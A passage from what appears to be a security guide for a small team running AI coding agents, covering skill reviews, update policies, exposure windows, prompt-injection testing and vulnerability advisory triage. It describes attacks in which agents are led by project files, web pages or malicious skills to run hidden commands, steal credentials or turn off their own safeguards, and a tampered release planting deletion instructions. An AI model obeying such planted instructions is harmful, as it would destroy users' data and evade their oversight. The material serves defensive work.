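This is almost certainly an overestimate. The researchers left out skills with three commits or fewer, and a few very active skills raise the average. The total probably also includes the commit that created each skill, which the team would have covered in its first review. Wang and colleagues found that only 40% of the skills they sampled had ever changed, with a median of two revisions among those that had. At those rates, about five of 12 skills would change, with about ten revisions in total. That is probably too low, because Wang and colleagues counted a skill as unchanged if they couldn't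 download its history in time, and because the median doesn't reflect how often the most active skills change.

A reviewer could cover 107 commits across 12 skills in about 28 reviews by waiting until a skill has been unchanged for a week, then reading all the changes since the last review as one comparison. The commits have 95 gaps between them, and if 83.1% of the gaps last less than a week, as in Huang and colleagues' data, only about 16 are longer. These longer gaps divide the commits into roughly 28 bursts. A skill that never stays unchanged for a week would need a fixed review date instead, such as the first Monday of the month.

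If each comparison takes 15 minutes to read and record, and a quarter of them need another hour in the sandbox, 28 reviews would take about 14 hours over nearly eight months, or less than two hours a month for the whole team. Reading each of the 107 commits separately would take almost 27 hours before any testing. The work for ten revisions would fit into one day.

Scanning adds little time if a team keeps track of the findings it has already checked. *Skills are the new npm install, so we scanned ours* (Alfred and Bob, 2026) describes how a small team ran Nvidia's SkillSpector on the skills, plugins and settings that its agents use. Scanning a skill took about 3.5 seconds. Reading the 276 serious findings was the slow part, and 269 of them were false alarms and none revealed a malicious skill. The team now repeats the scan every night and gets an alert only for findings that nobody has reviewed.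 Its scanner blocked nine of ten malicious test skills the team had written, but SkillSpector did poorly on real malicious skills at ClawHub, which is a reason to keep up manual review even when a scan raises no alerts.

Some of the 12 skills will need more work than others. Two or three that depend on a frequently changing product could take up most of the hours, while some of the others might not change all year. If one skill needs a new review every two weeks, the team should reassess whether it saves more time than its reviews take, and consider writing a shorter skill to replace it.

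## Updating the agent software and the model

Pinning a skill works only if the agent software enforces the pin. The same program checks permissions, runs commands and handles credentials, so a flaw in it can make all of the team's reviews ineffective. Its updates need a different policy from skill revisions because a developer can read the changes to a two-page skill in 15 minutes, but nobody on a ten-person team can read every change to a large program that may have several releases a week.

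### Updates that close flaws and updates that open them

The main reason to update is to close known flaws. NVD's *CVE-2026-29783 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, describes one in Copilot CLI, GitHub's coding agent for the terminal. The agent's check for read-only shell commands let through some that did more than read data. Someone who could influence what the agent read, for example through a file in a project, could get it to run a hidden command. GitHub fixed this in March 2026. Two months later it fixed a second serious flaw, involving Git repositories nested inside a project, according to OSV's *GHSA-9ccr-r5hg-74gf* (2026).

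Updates have fixed flaws in all five agents below. The security company Check Point found the ones in Codex and Cursor.

| Agent | What was wrong | What it allowed | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | It could start add-ons for Yarn, a package tool, before the developer had agreed to trust a folder | Code in an unfamiliar project could run without approval | 1.0.39 (2025) |
| Codex CLI | It started MCP servers named in a project's own settings without asking | Code in an unfamiliar project could run without approval | 0.23.0 (August 2025) |
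| Copilot CLI | It mistook some commands for read-only ones | Hidden commands could run | 0.0.423 (March 2026) |
| Cursor | It kept its approval of an MCP server after someone changed what the server ran | A harmless approved entry could become a harmful one | 1.3 (July 2025) |
| OpenClaw | Its control page accepted a gateway address from a link | An attacker could obtain the access token | 2026.1.29 (January 2026) |

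In four of the five cases, the agent could run something the developer had never approved. Even the most careful review of skills would not have prevented that. According to GCVE (2025), another vulnerability database, Claude Code users on standard automatic updates received the fix without doing anything.

An update can also open a flaw by adding a feature. *AI Coding Assistants’ Built-In Browsers Open a Path to Developer Secrets* (Smith, November 2026) described a group of flaws called EMBRACE in the browsers built into five coding tools: Cursor, Copilot, Codex, VS Code and Claude Desktop. A malicious web page could exploit them to steal credentials, read local files or get the agent to turn off its own safeguards. A version with no browser could not have had these flaws. The update that built a browser into Cursor's editor in autumn 2025 made it easier for developers to test web pages,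 but it also gave attackers a new way in.

Adding an agent to an existing program can make older features dangerous, even if they were harmless when only a person could use them, because the agent may use them on instructions from a web page. BeyondMachines reports that the researcher Ari Marzouk found more than 30 flaws in over ten AI coding products, which led to 24 CVE numbers. The attacks used ordinary features of the underlying code editors.

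Default settings can also change, as when Anthropic made auto mode the starting mode in Claude Code. A new safeguard may be off by default. According to KBY Technologies' *GitHub Copilot Plugin-Only Setting and Agent 365 Audit Streaming*, Copilot offers secret scanning, which looks for exposed passwords and keys, but it is off until someone turns it on. After an update, the team should therefore compare the agent's settings with those in its inventory.

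### Releases that attackers altered

In July 2025, an attacker got a change into the public code of Amazon Q Developer, Amazon's coding assistant. The change added instructions for the agent to delete the user's files and cloud resources. Amazon shipped it in version 1.84.0 of the assistant's VS Code extension, which had nearly a million installations. In its security bulletin, Amazon blamed an access token with overly broad permissions and said a syntax error had kept the instructions from running. The company withdrew the version about a week after release and replaced it with 1.85.0.

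In February 2026, someone used a stolen publishing token to put version 2.3.0 of the coding agent Cline's command-line tool on npm. That version installed OpenClaw on developers' computers without asking. It stayed available for about eight hours and had roughly 4,000 downloads before Cline replaced it with 2.4.0. OpenClaw is not malware, but the attacker could have installed a password stealer in the same way.

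In both cases, the altered software came from the official source under an ordinary version number. Amazon published the extension itself, so checking the publisher's signature would not have revealed the problem. Users who updated automatically were the most likely to get these releases.

### Plugin4Shell

AIR found the Plugin4Shell flaw in the coding agents Claude Code, Codex, Copilot and Gemini CLI. When a marketplace pinned a plugin to a reviewed commit, the agents requested that commit but did not check that they had received it. Anyone who controlled the plugin's repository could have made the agents install different code while the pin still looked correct. That could be a dishonest author, someone who had stolen the maintainer's password or the new owner of an abandoned project.

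The victim only needed to have a reviewed and pinned plugin from a trusted marketplace, and did not have to click anything. AIR points out that a marketplace can't fully solve the problem because the missing check belongs in the agent, so users have to update the agent. AIR also says that customers of its own marketplace and filter were not affected, which is a sales claim as well as a finding.

The vendors responded very differently. AIR found the flaw in May 2026, told all four vendors in June and published its account on 17 September.

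| Agent | Response | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Fixed in 2.1.179 | Released 16 June; Anthropic confirmed the fix to AIR on 17 June |
| Codex | Fixed in 0.146.0 | Released 29 July; AIR verified the fix on 12 August |
| Copilot | No fix reported | None by the time AIR published |
| Gemini CLI | No fix planned | Google confirmed on 4 August that it was retiring the program |

The situation seems to have changed little since September. Google had already moved consumer users from Gemini CLI to its successor, Antigravity CLI, in June. Gemini CLI still has the flaw, and anyone who stays on it can reduce the risk only by removing plugins whose repositories other people control.

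It is harder to tell whether Copilot still has the flaw. According to GitHub's documentation, later changes in a plugin's repository don't affect a pinned plugin. The notes for a test version from about July, *github/copilot-cli v1.0.70-0*, list pinning to an exact commit as a new feature. By then AIR had already told Microsoft, GitHub's owner, about the flaw. GitHub's notes from late November, collected in Releasebot's *Copilot CLI Updates & Release Notes* (2026), don't indicate a fix. GitHub may have fixed the flaw earlier in the autumn or without mentioning it, but it is safer to assume that Copilot still has it.

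KBY Technologies reports that GitHub now lets administrators require Copilot's skills, hooks and MCP servers to come through plugins. This gives a company one place to control what its developers install. But if Copilot still doesn't check what it receives through plugins, more of the company's add-ons will be installed without that check.

The ten-person team would have had some protection because it installs skills from copies in its own code repository. An outsider would have needed control of that repository to exploit the flaw. Plugins installed directly from an outside marketplace would not have had this protection.

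### How long users were exposed

The exposure window is the time during which an installation can be attacked through a given flaw. For Plugin4Shell, nobody has published when each agent first had the flaw, so the calculation below starts on 31 May, the latest day AIR could have found it. The true windows are longer, by the same amount for everyone who had a given agent installed throughout.

| When the user updates | Claude Code | Codex | Days exposed after AIR published |
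|---|---|---|---|
| On the day of the fixed release | 16 days | 59 days | 0 |
| 30 days after the fixed release | 46 days | 89 days | 0 |
| On 17 September, after reading about the flaw | 109 days | 109 days | 0 |
| 30 days after reading about it | 139 days | 139 days | 30 |

Even Codex users who updated immediately were exposed for at least 59 days, because no fix was available sooner. Waiting a month to update nearly tripled the exposure for Claude Code users but lengthened it by only about half for Codex users.

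Always running month-old software worked better than expected. A user who did this got the Claude Code fix on 16 July and the Codex fix on 28 August, both before AIR published. A user who updated only after hearing of a flaw went 93 days without the available fix for Claude Code and 50 days without the one for Codex.

Users who had not updated may have been at risk even before publication. Codex's code is public, and the listed changes in version 0.146.0 include "Verify Git plugin SHA checkouts". From 29 July, an attacker could read that line, work out what had been missing, and look for the same omission in other agents. A user who waited until 28 August to update still had the flaw for 30 days after the fix became public.

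Attackers can exploit a flaw soon after it is published. foxxelabs' *Critical AI Infrastructure Under Attack* reports that attackers exploited a flaw in Langflow, a platform for building AI applications, within 20 hours of its disclosure. The security company Sysdig saw them build working attacks from the advisory's description alone. Exploiting Plugin4Shell would probably take longer, because an attacker first needs control of a plugin's repository, whereas Langflow often runs on servers that anyone on the internet can reach. Even so, delaying an update for a month after publication is hard to defend.

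### What the release notes left out

The release notes for Claude Code 2.1.179 have nine entries, on matters such as dropped connections, scrolling and how fast plugins load. None mentions the pin check, so someone using the notes to decide whether to install the release would have thought it could wait until the end of the month.

The Codex notes contained the relevant line, but a busy reader could easily have missed it. The summary in Tech Dev Notes' *Codex CLI 0.146.0* (2026) leaves it out and describes the release as having "light internal cleanup". Version 0.146.1 came out the next week, and its entry mentioned safer review defaults and clearer display of permission changes. According to *Codex CLI v0.146.1 Least-Privilege Runtime* (2026), that line covered six separate changes, which together tightened the agent's isolation more than any release since it gained permission profiles.

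Anthropic had a fair reason to say nothing in June, because the other three agents still had the flaw and a clear note would have helped attackers find it. That reason became weaker once AIR published, but on 18 September The Hacker News found no CVE number or advisory from any of the four vendors.

A security fix can be as easy to miss in long release notes as in short ones. GitHub released 15 versions of Copilot CLI between 24 and 28 November, 13 of them test versions, and the notes for one regular release run to hundreds of lines. Releasebot lists a fix to the handling of permitted tools among entries about table borders and cursor positions. If a user supplies an empty list of permitted tools, the agent now gets no tools, whereas previously it got all of them. Another fix concerns MCP servers with certain names, where approving a server's tools could also approve Copilot's own requests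 to run shell commands.

A team that installs only updates whose release notes mention security would have missed the Claude Code fix. It is safer to treat every release as a possible security fix and decide only how long to wait before installing it.

### Automatic, staged and delayed updates

Anthropic's Claude Code updates automatically by default in standard installations, and so does GitHub's Copilot CLI when installed through a package manager or its install script (GitHub, 2026). In a staged update, a few machines get the release first and the rest follow if nothing goes wrong. In a delayed update, every machine gets the release after a fixed wait.

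The table shows how these policies would have applied to a team of ten if the team had used each product. The Plugin4Shell column again counts from 31 May.

| Policy | Plugin4Shell in Claude Code | Cline 2.3.0, available for 8 hours | Amazon Q 1.84.0, available for about a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic | 16 days | Any laptop that updated in those hours | All ten laptops |
| Staged: two laptops at once, the rest after 3 days | 16 days on two, 19 on eight | At most two laptops | All ten laptops, unless the team noticed a problem |
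| One-week delay | 23 days | None | Possibly none |
| 30-day delay | 46 days | None | None |

A short wait gives most of the protection against bad releases that people discover quickly, but it leaves users exposed for a few more days to any flaw that the new release fixes. A 30-day wait would also have avoided the Amazon Q release, but eight or nine days would probably have been enough. Two incidents are too few to set an ideal delay, and an attacker who expects users to wait a week can write code that stays inactive for two weeks.

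The team waits 14 days for an ordinary skill revision but less for an agent software update, because more people are watching the agent software. A widely used agent has thousands of users and several security companies that inspect new releases, which is why Cline's problem lasted only hours. A flaw in the agent software also affects everything the agent does, so each extra day with an unfixed version is riskier.

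Waiting to update relies partly on other people to take the risk of installing a release first. Many users update automatically, and researchers can examine a release without putting it on a working laptop. This reliance would become a serious problem only if delays were the default everywhere, because if every team waited three days, a bad release might go unnoticed for three days longer.

A three-day staged update is reasonable for the ten-person team. The team should first update the test machine from the skill reviews, which has invented data and fake tokens. If two developers updated their ordinary laptops first, a release that stole credentials could take the team's real tokens from either one. After three days without problems in the tests or the news, the team would update all ten laptops. When a published flaw affects the version in use, the team should skip the wait and install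 the fix the same day, after quickly running the permission checks described below.

Teams without a test machine can get some of this benefit from the vendor. Claude Code's stable channel is usually about a week behind the latest version and skips releases with major faults. A team on that channel would have received the Plugin4Shell fix around 23 June.

Whatever the update policy, someone has to check that it works. The team's inventory showed that two laptops were unintentionally one version behind. An automatic update can fail because a laptop is asleep, a file is locked or a developer has turned updates off near a deadline. Checking the version number on every laptop once a week takes a few minutes.

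### Checking the code of a new release

A cautious team might want to inspect the software itself before installing it. The OpenClaw audit by Zhang and colleagues gives an idea of how well automated tools can do this. They used two code-analysis tools. Semgrep looks for patterns in the code, and CodeQL can also follow some of the data as it moves through a program.

The table gives each tool's recall, the share of known flaws that it flagged, on the 217 later advisories.

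| Tool | Recall with standard rules | Recall with rules for agents | Flaws still missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semgrep | 21.7% (47 flaws) | 66.8% (145 flaws) | 72 |
| CodeQL | 13.8% (30 flaws) | 75.1% (163 flaws) | 54 |

Recall on the new flaws was within four percentage points of recall on the flaws used to write the rules. This suggests that the rules generalise to new flaws, but not that they would work as well on Claude Code or Codex.

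Recall also doesn't measure false alarms, so a tool that flagged every line of code would find all 217 flaws and still be useless. Zhang and colleagues conclude that their method needs a further filter before everyday use because their rules raised so many false alarms on current code.

Such tools are useful before a release to maintainers who know their own code. For the ten-person team, spending days sorting through warnings about somebody else's program would be a poor use of time, and the code for many agents isn't fully public anyway. The audit also leaves out failures that depend on the model's judgement. The team can learn more by testing how the updated agent behaves.

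### Retesting after a change

Both the software and the model need testing because they affect each other. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, the model correctly refuses a dangerous request, but the software drops the refusal while processing the output. The agent could therefore be unsafe even if each part passed its own tests.

Permission checks are the quickest tests. On the test machine, a developer asks the agent to write a file outside the project, run a command that needs approval and contact an address that isn't on the permitted list. The software should block each action or ask first, whatever the model outputs. These checks either pass or fail, take about ten minutes and are worth running after every software update. They would have revealed the change to auto mode on a laptop where the team expected to approve every command.

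The team can also rerun the ordinary tasks from its skill reviews and compare the logs, as it does when a skill changes. A new model may finish a task equally well but contact a service the old one never used.

Prompt-injection tests check whether the agent obeys instructions in outside text. The developer invents a ticket containing a harmless instruction, such as to create an empty file with a particular name, and checks whether the agent follows it while working on another task. Because a model can respond differently to the same text, one run proves little. The team should repeat these tests whenever the model changes and after software updates that affect how the agent builds its prompt.

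The team has to know which model it is using to know when to test. Copilot CLI's July test version let a project specify a fixed model, which makes an unplanned switch less likely. Until late November, however, the program could silently switch to another provider if the chosen one was unavailable. GitHub replaced the silent switch with an error message. The regular release of 23 November also added GPT-6.2 Astra to the available models, along with hundreds of unrelated changes. A developer who installed that release and tried the new model the same afternoon would have changed the software and the model together. If the tests then went badly, the team would have to rerun them with the old model to find the cause.

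### What a clean result can prove

An updated agent that resists all 100 injection attempts in a test could still have a true failure rate of about 3%. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the agent resists all 100 with probability (1 − p)^100. At p = 3%, that is 4.8%, or about one test in 20, which statisticians usually treat as the limit of what the data can rule out. As a rule of thumb, if none of n attempts succeeds, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n.

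Even a 3% success rate is dangerous because an attacker can keep trying. The chance that at least one of 50 independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.97^50, or 78%. An attacker could make those attempts by submitting 50 tickets from a customer account over a few months.

More attempts narrow the range slowly. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 1%, the team would need about 300 attempts without a success, and for 0.1% it would need about 3,000. Comparing two models also takes many attempts. If the old model failed once in 100 attempts and the new one failed four times, the difference may be chance, because two equally good models would produce a gap at least that large about 37% of the time. Reliably detecting an increase from 2% to 5% would take nearly 600 attempts per model.

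Small tests can still reveal large problems. If an update raised the failure rate to 10%, for example because it stopped marking tickets as outside material, 30 attempts would have a 96% chance of producing at least one failure. At two minutes each, they would take an hour of machine time.

All these figures assume that trials are independent, but often they aren't. If the team writes ten test instructions and runs each ten times, it has 100 results but only ten different attacks. In the worst case, each instruction always gives the same outcome, so 100 clean results would be no more informative than ten and would be compatible with a true rate of up to 26%. Writing many different instructions is therefore better than repeating a few.

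Real success rates can be higher or lower than the formula predicts. In the graphical-interface test of Claude Opus 4.6 without safeguards, the attack success rate was 17.8% for one attempt. It would have reached 79% after eight independent attempts, but the measured rate was 78.6% after 200. Some situations were probably much harder to attack than others, so repeated attempts on them added little. An attacker who learns from each failure could do better than the formula predicts.

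### Published rates for different models

The team can't run thousands of attempts for every model, so it may prefer to use published results. The results below are hard to compare because they come from different tests.

| Model or agent | Test | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no safeguards | 17.8% after 1 attempt; 78.6% after 200 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan's broad test | 5.5% after 15 attempts |
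| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan's broad test | 2.0% after 15 attempts |
| Claude Opus 5 | 129 browser scenarios | 0% |
| Gemini CLI | 2,826 malicious skills | 95.5% to 96.1% |
| Qwen Code | 2,826 malicious skills | 71.6% to 74.0% |

Only the two Gray Swan results for Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 compare model versions directly, and they show a clear improvement. If the 15 attempts were independent, the attack success rate for a single attempt fell from roughly 0.4% to 0.13%. The team would need more than 2,000 attempts without a successful attack to confirm a rate that low. Its own tests can therefore reveal a serious problem in its setup, but they can't verify the supplier's figure.

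The last two rows come from an August 2026 study by Yang and colleagues, described in *Malicious Skill Files and the Agent Plugins Supply Chain* (2026). The attacks succeeded far more often than in the other tests, probably because an agent is supposed to follow its skills but only read tickets and web pages. A team that moves to a more resistant model should not expect it to protect as well against malicious skills as against attacks in tickets or web pages. The study reports rates for whole agents, so the gap of more than 20 percentage points between the two agents could come from their models, their software or both.

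A published rate also applies only to the version and settings tested. A developer who chose GPT-6.2 Astra on the day Copilot CLI added it could not have found its rate in this table. A team in that position could use the new model for code and internal documents first, and keep the old model on customers' tickets until the injection tests are done.

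## Learning of new vulnerabilities and deciding which need action

The ten-person team normally waits three days before installing a new version of its agent software, but it skips the wait when a published flaw affects the version in use. Someone on the team therefore has to hear about the flaw soon after publication. News of a flaw passes through several people and databases before it reaches users, and it can stall at almost every stage. Most notices that reach the team will need no action, so it also needs a quick way to pick out the few that do.

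### From the finder to the user

The record of one minor OpenClaw flaw shows how slow this process can be. When OpenClaw restored a damaged settings file, it set permissions that let anyone else with an account on the same computer read the new copy. According to GCVE's *CVE-2026-53856* (2026), someone using the name Kaze310 reported the problem.

A finder usually reports a flaw privately to the maintainer, who confirms it, writes a fix, releases a new version and then publishes an advisory. On GitHub, the maintainer can publish without anyone else's approval, and the advisory gets an identifier beginning with GHSA. OpenClaw fixed the settings-file flaw in version 2026.4.24, apparently released around 24 April, judging by its number. The flaw became public on 28 May, about five weeks later.

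CVE numbers come from a separate international programme, and only approved organisations, known as CVE Numbering Authorities, can assign them. These include software makers, GitHub and some security companies. VulnCheck, a vulnerability research company, published the CVE record for this flaw on 16 June. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, added its own assessment 32 minutes later and listed no known exploitation.

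From there the record spreads to other databases. NVD, the US government's vulnerability database, adds details such as the affected products. OSV, which Google started, lists the affected versions of open-source packages in a format that programs can read. Security scanners compare these records with the software on a computer and warn the owner of any match.

A company that acted only on CVEs would have learned of the flaw 53 days after the fix's apparent release date. A team that installed every release three days after it came out would have had the fix for about seven weeks by then.

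Some reports stall with the maintainer. Akhond and colleagues confirmed 180 security reports in OpenClaw's ordinary issue tracker, where anyone could read them, including attackers. When the researchers collected the reports, 43 were still open, though some of those flaws may already have been fixed, because maintainers sometimes forget to close an issue.

Records can also be incomplete. Zhang and colleagues could not find the code change that fixed the flaw for 130 of 602 OpenClaw advisories, even using OSV. *Never Emitted* (2026) examined 309 GitHub advisories with CVE numbers and found that the CVE programme's own service had no record for six of them.

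In April 2026 NIST, which runs NVD, announced that it would no longer try to add details to every CVE. It gives priority to flaws that attackers are known to exploit and to flaws in software that the US government uses or in other critical software. The remaining CVEs still appear in NVD but may never get these details. Many tools use the details to match a flaw to a product, so a team that relies on such a tool could miss a flaw that NVD lists.

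### The OpenClaw surge

OpenClaw put unusual strain on this system. Suwansathit and colleagues divide its early advisories into three waves. A coordinated audit produced 73 by 16 February, and another 150 followed in the last 12 days of February, while the maintainers were still adding fixes from the audit. By 15 April, 247 more had arrived. Zhang and colleagues counted 602 advisories between 31 January and 15 May, or almost six a day. About a third of the 446 they could study in detail were of high or critical severity.

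Few of OpenClaw's early advisories had a CVE. Gooding (2026) reports in *OpenClaw Advisory Surge Highlights Gaps Between GHSA and CVE Tracking* that the project published more than 200 within three weeks of going viral and had 255 on its security page by 10 March. VulnCheck asked to handle 170 that had no CVE, using DIBS, a signal that one numbering authority sends to tell the others it intends to evaluate a flaw. VulnCheck said its customers had asked about these flaws and it wanted them numbered before attackers exploited them.

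The company had first contacted two OpenClaw maintainers. One did not respond, and the other wrote, "GHSA's are fine at this stage, thanks." MITRE, which helps run the CVE programme, then rejected the request. It argued that DIBS is for claiming a specific vulnerability that meets the programme's criteria, not a whole supplier. VulnCheck accepted that a mass request was probably the wrong format, and individual flaws could still get CVE numbers in other ways.

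The security engineer Jerry Gamblin used OpenClaw to build a public tracker of OpenClaw's flaws. On 11 March, the *OpenClaw CVE & Security Advisory Tracker* (2026) listed 81 published CVEs, about a third of the number of advisories on the project's page. Of those 81, 46 were dated 5 March. CVEfeed, a site that collects CVE records, listed 244 by 8 April, and vuln.today's *Openclaw* listed 695 by 18 October.

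The October total can't be compared directly with the 602 advisories, because it covers five more months and includes related products such as ClawHub. The exact share of OpenClaw advisories that now have a CVE is therefore unclear, but it is probably well above a third. VulnCheck itself assigned the CVE number for the settings-file flaw in June, so MITRE's refusal seems to have affected how numbers were assigned more than whether they were assigned.

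### Whether a flaw needs a CVE

The rejected request started an argument about whether the missing CVE numbers mattered. Josh Bressers, a vice president at the security company Anchore, thought MITRE was being pedantic when somebody had offered to do the work. He said many organisations ignore any flaw without a CVE, which he called "an annoying reality". Gooding adds that most security tools for large companies are built around CVEs, so a flaw with only a GHSA may never show up in them.

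Alexandre Dulaunoy, who leads security research at CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, questioned why a flaw needs a CVE if it already has a documented, public GHSA. He would replace the hierarchy around one central catalogue with many sources of equal standing. Leonardo Lanzi, of the Italian response team GARR-CERT, said that a single catalogue is a single point of failure.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Bressers was describing the tools companies have today, while Dulaunoy was describing how the system ought to work. Bressers also agreed that the better security programmes already use other identifiers.

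Dulaunoy's approach is practical now for a small team. Ten people with one agent and four MCP servers can read five advisory pages directly. A company with thousands of programs can't read a page for each one, and it will depend on CVEs until its scanners handle other identifiers equally well.

Using several sources also creates problems. The same flaw may appear under both a GHSA and a CVE, and someone has to notice that they match. Some records also still use OpenClaw's earlier names, first Clawdbot and then Moltbot, so Gamblin's tracker recommends searching for all three names.

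### What an unreviewed advisory means for alerts

Many developers learn of flaws from Dependabot, a GitHub service that compares the packages a project uses with the GitHub Advisory Database. It sends alerts only for advisories that GitHub's staff have reviewed. The reviewers identify the right package and check which versions have the flaw and which version fixes it.

GitHub's *A year of open source vulnerability trends* explains that a reviewer has already looked at most advisories labeled unreviewed and found that they affect no package in the systems GitHub covers. The real backlog is therefore smaller than the total number of unreviewed advisories, which UC Irvine researchers cited by Gooding put at more than 213,000 in April 2024. They estimated that clearing all of them would take about 95 years.

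The delays that began in 2026 are a more serious problem. According to GitHub's *Inside the Advisory Database and what happens when vulnerability volume breaks records* (2026), private vulnerability reports on GitHub rose from about 550 a week in January to more than 3,000 a week for most of May. GitHub published 1,560 reviewed advisories that month, over five times its usual number, but still fell behind.

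*Agents on the Patch Path* (Segal, Segal and colleagues, 2026) measured how long advisories waited for GitHub's review after being published on a project's own page. The median wait was 0.4 days for advisories that entered GitHub's database in January, 5.7 days in May, 29.3 in July and 41.4 in September. These figures exclude advisories still awaiting review on 23 September. GitHub tries to review critical flaws first, which should shorten the wait for some of them.

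During the wait, the advisory is public on the project's page, where attackers can read it, but users who rely on Dependabot get no alert. At September's median wait, the alert would arrive about six weeks late. Anyone can avoid this delay by following the project's page directly.

Dependabot also covers only part of an agent's setup. It checks the packages that a code project lists, so it would not detect an outdated agent installed on a laptop. The database covers package systems such as npm and PyPI, but GitHub's 2025 list of these systems includes no skill marketplace. For the example team, Dependabot could monitor the packages that two skills' scripts import if the team lists them in its repository, but it would not monitor the 12 skills themselves.

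### Malicious skills and quiet fixes

A CVE normally describes a weakness in a product that people are expected to keep using, whereas the remedy for malware is to delete it. GitHub explains that marketplaces typically take malware down, and that it isn't eligible for the usual process that leads to a CVE and an NVD entry. The hundreds of malicious skills in the ClawHavoc campaign were therefore handled through takedowns and research reports, and a team searching a CVE database for one of their names would probably have found nothing.

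GitHub publishes separate malware advisories to fill part of this gap. It issued 7,197 in 2025, 69% more than the year before. GitHub's *Dependabot alerts on malicious packages across more ecosystems* (2026) reports that in July 2026 it began importing reports from a shared collection run by the Open Source Security Foundation. GitHub's *How we took malware advisories beyond npm* says the coverage includes eight package systems. A developer who turns on malware alerts might learn that a skill's script imports a malicious package, but the alerts would not help if the harmful part of the skill is text written in English.

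A skill's removal from its marketplace may be the only notice its users get, and the reason is often unclear. The author may have deleted or moved it, or rivals may have forced it out. vuln.today describes a flaw in the self-hosted version of ClawHub's software that let four ordinary accounts hide any skill, including official ones, without a moderator's decision. If a skill the team uses disappears, the team should stop using its copy until someone finds out why, but it shouldn't assume the skill was malicious.

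Flaws that are fixed quietly get no CVE number because nobody has to request one. A company that finds a flaw in its own agent can fix it in an ordinary release and never publish an advisory. Requesting a CVE takes extra work and draws attention to the flaw, sometimes before users have updated. Even Plugin4Shell had no CVE the day after its publication.

A flaw without a CVE number can also be missed at later stages. CISA keeps a catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited, but a flaw needs a CVE number before CISA can add it. If an agent's flaw is not in the catalogue, that is therefore weak evidence that nobody is exploiting it.

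### A watch list for the team

No single source covers vulnerabilities in the agent, its skills and its servers, so the team needs a short list of places to check. In this example, two people share most of the work. The updates lead looks after software with version numbers, and the skills lead looks after the internal catalogue of approved skills. They cover for each other during holidays.

| Component | What to watch | Owner | How often |
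|---|---|---|---|
| Agent software | The maker's security advisories and release notes; the project's GitHub advisory page, if it has one | Updates lead | Email alerts; weekly check that they still work |
| Model | The supplier's notices of new models, retirements and safety changes | Updates lead | Monthly, and before any switch |
| 4 MCP servers | Each server's GitHub advisory page; OSV | Updates lead | Email alerts where available; otherwise twice a week |
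| 12 skills | The original repositories; marketplace removals and new warnings | Skills lead | Weekly |
| Packages used by skill scripts | Dependabot, with malware alerts on; OSV | Skills lead | Automatic, daily |
| All software with a CVE | CISA's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities | Updates lead | Automatic, daily |
| Everything, including flaws without a number | Two or three security news sites and research blogs | A different developer each week | Twice a week |

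The sources overlap on purpose, but they aren't fully independent. For example, OSV takes many of its records from GitHub, so a delay at GitHub can delay both. The project's own page and the research blogs are the best protection against such delays.

Email alerts matter most for the agent software. With a weekly check, the team would learn of a new flaw three or four days late on average and a week late at worst. News about the skills can wait a little longer because they are pinned to reviewed copies, but the team should still hear quickly if a skill was malicious from the start. The news sites are likely to report this sooner than the repositories.

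The remaining checks should take well under an hour a week. A longer list of sources could easily be less effective, because people soon stop reading a feed that rarely concerns them. Every few months, the team can test the list by picking a recently published flaw and checking when each source first mentioned it.

### Five questions for each advisory

For each notice, the team can ask five questions, starting with the ones that are quickest to answer:

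1. Is the software installed on any of our machines?
2. Is our version affected?
3. Can an attacker reach the flaw in our setup?
4. Is anyone exploiting it?
5. Is there a fix?

If the answer to any of the first three questions is clearly no, the team records the reason in one line and ends the review. The answers to the last two determine how fast to act and what to do. The team should fix a reachable flaw even if no one is known to be exploiting it, because the first victims may not have noticed the attack yet. If there is no fix, the team can turn off the affected feature or stop using the software.

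Suppose the developer who set up the forgotten laptop followed an old guide and installed OpenClaw version 2026.1.16-2, from when the program was still called Clawdbot, and the laptop still runs it. The team now checks three advisories against that version.

| | CVE-2026-25253 | CVE-2026-26323 | CVE-2026-53856 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What was wrong | The control page accepted a gateway address from a link and sent the access token there | A script for OpenClaw's maintainers used untrusted text in a command | A restored settings file was readable by other accounts on the computer |
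| Severity, out of 10 | 8.8 | 8.6 | 5.5 |
| Installed? | Yes, under the name Clawdbot | Yes | Yes |
| Version affected? | Yes; fixed in 2026.1.29 | Yes; fixed in 2026.2.14 | No; only 2026.4.23 is affected |
| Reachable? | Yes, if someone opens a malicious link in the laptop's browser | No; ordinary installations don't include the script | Not needed |
| Decision | Act today | Record and close | Record and close |

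A search of the laptop for "openclaw" might have missed the program, which has a different name there, and ended the first review too early. In April, CVEfeed showed none of OpenClaw's CVEs in CISA's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities, but it counted 278 pieces of public exploit code for them. Version 2026.1.29 fixed this flaw. Because nobody uses the laptop's agent any more, the simplest response is to remove the program and cancel its chat token the same day.

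The second flaw has almost the same severity score but needs no action, because it could harm only someone working on OpenClaw's own source code. The third shows why the exact version range matters. The old laptop has plenty of other flaws but not this one, because a later version introduced it. If the laptop had been running version 2026.4.23, the next step would have been to check whether anyone else had an account on it.

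The team should reopen a closed case when its setup changes. For instance, attackers can't exploit a flaw in OpenClaw's connection to Slack until someone turns that connection on.

### Using severity scores

Severity scores can help the team decide what to read first. The usual score, CVSS, runs from 0 to 10 and describes how much damage a flaw could do and how hard it is to exploit. A second score, EPSS, estimates the chance that attackers will exploit a flaw within the next 30 days. For the settings-file flaw, the estimate was about one in a thousand in November.

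GitHub compared both scores with CISA's catalogue, using the advisories it reviewed in 2025. Of these, 18 described flaws that CISA listed as exploited. CVSS rated 1,629 advisories high or critical, and 16 of those (about 1%) were in the catalogue. EPSS put 107 in its top two groups, and 15 of those (14%) were in the catalogue. The EPSS list therefore included nearly as many exploited flaws as the CVSS list, though it was much shorter.

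The comparison probably makes EPSS look better than it is, because an EPSS score can rise after exploitation begins. Neither score reflects a particular team's setup. EPSS estimates what attackers will do across the whole internet, so a low score is weak evidence of safety for a team whose agent reads tickets from the public every day.

It is often easier to handle a large batch of advisories by checking which release fixes them than by assessing each flaw. On 26 September, vuln.today listed at least 14 new high-severity CVEs for OpenClaw that version 2026.7.1 had already fixed. Anyone running that version or a later one could have dismissed them all in a minute, while anyone on an older version needed one update, whichever of the flaws applied.

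### How AI changes the deadlines

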